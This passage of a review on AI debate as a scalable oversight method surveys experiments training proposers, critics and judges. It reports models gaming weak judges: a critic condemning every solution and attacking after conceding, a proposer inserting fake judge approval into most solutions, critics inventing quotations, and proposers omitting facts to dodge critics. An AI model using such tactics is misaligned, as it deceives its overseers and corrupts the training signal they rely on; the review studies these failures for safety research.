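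Researchers could directly test what happens in Disagreement Resolution when one participant does not cooperate. They could tell one consultant to argue for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another, while its partner cooperates as usual, and then apply the same score.

The score still depends on how well current models imitate dishonesty when told to, and a model that deceives unprompted might use different arguments. An average can also hide rare disasters, since a protocol that strongly favours the truth on 99 questions but rewards a dangerous lie on the hundredth will still score highly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest also comparing protocols on their worst results, since an AI may need to get only one piece of vulnerable code past its overseer to cause serious harm.

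## What happens when debaters are trained to win

In most experiments so far, the debaters followed written instructions and did not learn from the verdicts. Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, with an algorithm adjusting the debaters after each debate to make whatever persuaded the judge more likely. A critic that helps when it is only prompted may therefore behave differently after thousands of debates in which it is rewarded for persuading the judge.

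In the opening section's worked example, the critic won 14.4 debates on average by naming real flaws and could win another 17.5 by attacking every right answer, so a reward for winning encourages spurious critiques. As the proposer improves, real flaws become rarer and spurious critiques make up more of the critic's possible wins. With 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, the same critic would win about 24 debates with spurious critiques and about 2 by naming real flaws.

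The proposer may also learn to please the judge or to avoid the objections a particular critic tends to raise. Training may never reach the optimal play that the proofs assume. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a very small model on prover-estimator debate, and it fell into uninformative strategies, though a larger model might do better.

### Early training runs with assigned answers

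In 2023, Anthropic trained debaters based on Claude 2 to argue over questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Each debater wrote one argument for its assigned answer without seeing its opponent's argument, and received a higher reward the more the judge favored its answer. Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones. Anthropic also trained the judge on correct answers, and the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained without any arguments stayed at about 67%. The improvement seems to have come mainly from the judge's training, because stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

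A year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that training only the debaters raised judge accuracy by four percentage points. They used a small Llama model as the debater and a GPT-4 Turbo judge that they had tuned on human verdicts. The debater wrote two versions of a speech, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. Accuracy did not improve when they trained consultants to persuade the judge without an opponent.

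After training, debaters quoted 96% more of the story, while consultants quoted 70% less and repeated themselves. The debaters' skill also carried over to a new judge. Their win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of the judge they trained with. However, verdicts were just as accurate when each side gave a single speech and nobody could reply, so the replies probably did not cause the gain in accuracy.

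Both teams told the debaters which answer to defend, so training could not make the answers more accurate. Experiments in 2026 let the proposer write its own answer and measured how often the answer was right.

### Selecting winners instead of training

Training is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment imitated it with a method called best-of-N. It generated many solutions and critiques and selected the ones that did best with the judge.

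In a small hypothetical example, the proposer writes solution A, which is right, and solution B, which is wrong. The critic writes two critiques of each. The numbers are the judge's probability that the solution is right:

| Solution | No critique | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Average critique | Most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
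| B (wrong) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, a proposer trained to win picks B. With an ordinary critic, each solution scores the average of its two critiques, so the proposer picks A, which is the right choice. An optimised critic always uses its most damaging critique, and the proposer still picks A. But if critique 2 of solution A were spurious but persuasive and cut A's score to 0.05, the proposer would pick B with either critic.

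Arcadia's trees had 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. The group controlled how hard each side tried to win by calculating what would happen if it drew *n* items at random from its pool and kept the best. With a pool of *N* solutions, the proposer keeps the one ranked *r*-th from the bottom with probability

(*r*/*N*)*^n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)*^n*.

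For 50 solutions and ten draws, it keeps the very best one 18% of the time.

The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a smaller Qwen model that answered only "yes" or "no". The 28 questions were programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and theorems to prove in the proof checker Lean. Arcadia chose questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right.

When the proposer selected programs for the judge's approval alone, the programs became more convincing but were right less often. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, so optimising against a weak judge does not always lower accuracy. Adding a critic usually raised proposer accuracy further, and it reduced judge hacking on programs and Lean proofs. Letting the proposer answer the critic raised accuracy again on programs and puzzles but lowered it on Lean. Optimising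 the critiques or the rebuttals made no clear difference on any of the three tasks.

To check whether the extra text alone could explain the gains, Arcadia gave the proposer a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

The evidence that optimising the critic makes no difference is weaker than the evidence that adding a critic helps. With so few questions, the experiment could have missed a small effect. On five of the ten programming problems, optimisation raised accuracy because it favoured critiques with a working counterexample. On another problem, even the best critic could not compute a counterexample, and optimisation lowered accuracy. The critics also had no private reasoning, and critics that do might gain more from optimisation.

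An ordinary critic in this design is also better than it sounds, because its score is averaged over many critiques. According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia's post, averaging the extra critiques helped a great deal, but picking the most damaging one helped very little, except on programs when the proposer could reply. A training run that generates only one critique per solution would not get the benefit of averaging.

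Best-of-N also works on one question at a time, so it cannot show whether a model would learn a trick that fools the judge on every question, which is a particular danger in real training.

### A critic that learned to condemn everything

Kenton and colleagues discuss an experiment by another team in which a critic learned such a trick. That team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The judge was a much weaker Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The proposer's accuracy rose more during training with a critic than without one, but less than when the model trained on the answer key.

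Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a flaw. In a version with four turns, it agreed that the solution was correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, did too, but the change was slower. The rules encouraged the critic's attacks because it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution, and it always had the last word. The size of debate's advantage is uncertain because the published results come from one training run per setup, and the team had refined its debate prompts more than its prompts for training without a critic.

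The proposer improved even as its judge got worse because this kind of training compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above average. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic later persuades it to accept only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the solutions are right, judge accuracy falls from 75% to 57.5%. But right solutions still score higher on average than wrong ones, so training still pushes the proposer toward right solutions.

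The difference between the two acceptance rates (Youden's J) has fallen from 0.50 to 0.15. The proposer therefore learns from a much weaker signal, and chance has more influence on which solutions training reinforces. If the critic won every debate, the difference would be zero and the proposer would learn nothing.

### Training with a judge that held up

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a larger experiment in which the judge's performance stayed stable. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It solved about 67% of the test problems by itself. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

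Each debate had four stages:

1. Alice, the proposer, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge decides eight separate times whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of the eight votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. One model plays both parts and learns from both. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

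| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | Judge's ability to tell right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.63% | Fell steadily |
| Debate | 74.75% | Stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.31% | No judge involved |

Debate recovered 2.12 of the 4.68 percentage points between the other two methods, which is the 45% given in the opening section.

Kenton and colleagues consider debate's stability more important than the two-point gain. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key would see only the rising reward and would not know when to stop training.

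In the transcripts from training without a critic, Alice began adding fake approval from the judge or a critic to her solutions. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In debate, Alice did not develop the habit of faking approval, although she still took unjustified shortcuts.

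Such tricks also carry over easily to new problems. A model trained on the answer key did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but a model trained with the judge earned nearly the same reward on both. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across all questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, a model that trains on even a few problems where it can fool the judge could learn to fool the judge everywhere.

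The evidence that debate has the higher peak is fairly good, but weaker than the published statistics imply. The published probability is 99.87%, based on four debate runs and three runs without a critic. The researchers acknowledge that this figure overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

Debate training may also have looked stable partly because Alice learned more slowly. To keep training steady, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. A slower learner would take longer to hack the judge. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they do not show how much slower learning contributed. Comparisons of each debater with slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent are somewhat reassuring. Both sides seem to have stopped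 improving after about 40% of training, and accuracy still did not fall.

### Why critiques needed a word limit

The stable results depended on the word limit for critiques mentioned in the opening section. Without it, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge tended to treat a long critique as a strong one, and Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Bob also had the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before he wrote, while she had to prepare for any objection. When Bob wins regardless of the answer, Alice gets no more reward for right solutions than for wrong ones, so she learns nothing about mathematics from the judge's votes.

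The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. Peak accuracy was similar with all three. With 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. Bob's private reasoning had no word limit, so he could still look for a flaw at length before describing it.

A short length limit works well when an error is easy to state. In one published debate, Alice had to find the minimum of an expression. She assumed that a cubic equation had three positive roots at a particular point, and Bob replied in a few sentences that it had only one there, so her minimum was unattainable. An objection that depends on a long calculation might not fit. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them, but they would prefer a restriction that leaves more room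 for explanation.

Instructions to be honest did not restrain the critic, Bob. In most runs, his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when he behaved just as he did when prompted to attack. Some of his critiques pointed out steps that Alice had skipped. Others quibbled about the wording of the problem, which won him some of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

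Training on the reward also overrode bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong but convincing answers, her accuracy started much lower but reached about the same peak as usual, both with and without a critic. Apparently it was easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model whose training had made it deceptive might be harder to correct than one only following a prompt.

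### Knowing the truth and convincing the judge

Bob's reward stopped rising fairly early in training, so the researchers tested whether he could have learned more. They kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob with the answer key. He learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for the judge reaching the correct verdict.

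Bob could therefore learn to recognise wrong answers much more easily than he could learn to convince the judge that they were wrong. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict. Bob's task was also harder than usual because he had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

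The debates may have been hard to judge because the judge ruled only on Alice's final answer. A solution can contain a bad step and still reach the right result, so finding an error does not prove the answer wrong. The judge may have to solve the problem itself to tell whether the error mattered. In cross-examination, by contrast, one faulty step decides the debate.

### Whether the critic has to train with the proposer

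Arcadia found that an ordinary prompted critic worked about as well as an optimised one, but Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. In their preliminary runs, using a critic that did not learn was no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. They give few details of these runs, so other differences between the critics may have contributed.

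*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly, using an outside check instead of a persuadable judge. The critic names one claim in a biography that is likely to be false, or one test that a program is likely to fail. The check then determines whether the critic is right, so a spurious critique earns no reward.

When the task was writing programs, a fixed critic became less useful because the proposer learned to avoid the errors it looked for. Over three rounds, the share of the critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. A critic trained alongside the proposer stayed above 39%. Training the critic had a much smaller effect on the proposer, which solved 93.3% of the 164 problems in a standard test with the trained critic and 92.1% with the fixed one, a difference of two problems.

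Biographies showed another way to evade a critic, which is to say less:

| Critic | True facts per biography | False facts per biography | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Unchanging | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained with the proposer | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The unchanging critic did slightly better if judged only by the share of true facts. But the proposer trained with it learned to leave out true facts along with false ones, while the proposer with the trained critic learned to include more true facts than before.

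*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) makes a similar case for critics that help a model revise its writing. As the model improves, it no longer needs some advice and can use advice that was once too difficult.

These findings are consistent if an unchanging critic becomes outdated only gradually. Arcadia's proposer chose among solutions that one model had already written, so it had little chance to adapt to the critic, whereas a proposer in a long training run has thousands of chances. But when a weak judge decides, training the critic also teaches it what fools that judge. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem with their outside check. When they replaced its results with random ones, the share of true facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below where it had started.

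To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to train one proposer against a fixed critic and another against a critic that learns, with the same starting model, judge and word limit. Training would also have to run long enough that the first proposer could learn to evade the fixed critic.

### When a rebuttal helps

The evidence on letting the proposer answer the critic is similarly mixed:

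| Experiment | Task and judge | Effect of adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Programs and puzzles, no training | Verdicts about as accurate |
| Arcadia Alignment | Programs and puzzles, one-word judge | Proposer more accurate |
| Arcadia Alignment | Lean proofs, one-word judge | Proposer less accurate |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics, normal judge | No advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics, weakened judge | Proposer more accurate |

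Elasky and colleagues do not take their result as evidence against using rebuttals in training, where the critic may learn to make objections that need an answer.

Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Bob then bluffed more, inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics and its performance declined more slowly. The weakened judge trained Alice almost as well with a rebuttal as the normal judge did without one. However, Alice's replies also relied on emphatic language and accusations rather than purely honest argument.

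Rebuttals may therefore help most when a judge cannot recognize spurious critiques by itself. Arcadia's results on programs and puzzles fit this explanation, since its judge had to answer in one word. But when Arcadia let the judge reason before ruling on programs, the results with a critic and a rebuttal hardly changed, so the judge's strength is probably not the whole explanation.

It also does not explain the Lean results, where rebuttals raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. The judge apparently believed replies that defended faulty proofs. A Lean proof fails if a single command fails, and neither side could run the proof checker, so a confident reply may have been hard to test. Arcadia did not establish the cause.

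Who speaks last may matter more than the number of turns. In the experiments by Arcadia and by Kenton and colleagues, the extra turn gave the proposer the last word. In the MATH experiment, the longer format gave it back to the critic, who used it for an attack that nobody could answer. The MATH team suggested having both sides write their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious.

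### Whether the critic's honesty matters

A developer who trains a model this way may never show a critique to a user. Kenton and colleagues keep only Alice's first response and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defence attorney, who must make the best case whatever the facts, and accept that he may lie as long as Alice's answers become more accurate. Some of their evidence supports this. In an experiment with the weakened judge, they told both Alice and Bob to mislead. Bob kept inventing errors throughout training and made the judge less accurate, but Alice's accuracy still peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debate.

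The comparison with an attorney leaves out that Alice and Bob are the same model, so discarding Bob's words does not remove what the model learned from writing them. Kenton and colleagues want to use debate partly because models that learn to exploit errors in their supervision may become misaligned in other ways. A model rewarded for bluffing as Bob might also learn to exploit such errors, and their experiment did not test for that. Using separate models for the two roles would reduce this risk but require twice as much memory.

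A dishonest critic can also distort what Alice, the proposer, learns, even if accuracy rises. If the critic always objects to skipped steps, Alice may learn to write out every step, which could make her solutions easier to check. If it always quibbles about wording, she may learn to write defensively. Measuring only the accuracy of final answers would miss both effects.

Honesty matters more if someone wants to use the critic after training, for instance to help people review code. A critic that has learned to attack every solution would report problems in all of them, and reviewers could not tell which problems were real.

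### Training without an answer key

Every task in these experiments has answers that someone can check, including the biographies, which Wu and colleagues compared with Wikipedia. Researchers need such tasks to measure whether training works. But a developer who has the answers could train on them directly, which worked better than debate in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Debate would be most useful for work such as open-ended research or decisions that involve value judgements.

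Training may go worse on tasks where answers are harder to check. A mathematical objection is either valid or not, and even a weak judge can sometimes check it. A complaint that a research plan is "not rigorous enough" is much harder to refute, so a critic might win with it every time. The developer would also have trouble noticing that the judge was being misled. In the MATH experiment, researchers had to know which solutions were right to see that the judge was rejecting them.

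Kenton and colleagues suggest training smaller models on these tasks and replacing the answer key with a more powerful model that takes no part in the training. This could show whether the smaller judge is losing its ability to tell good work from bad. It would not reveal mistakes that both judges make, and it could not be used when training the most capable model, because no stronger model would be available.
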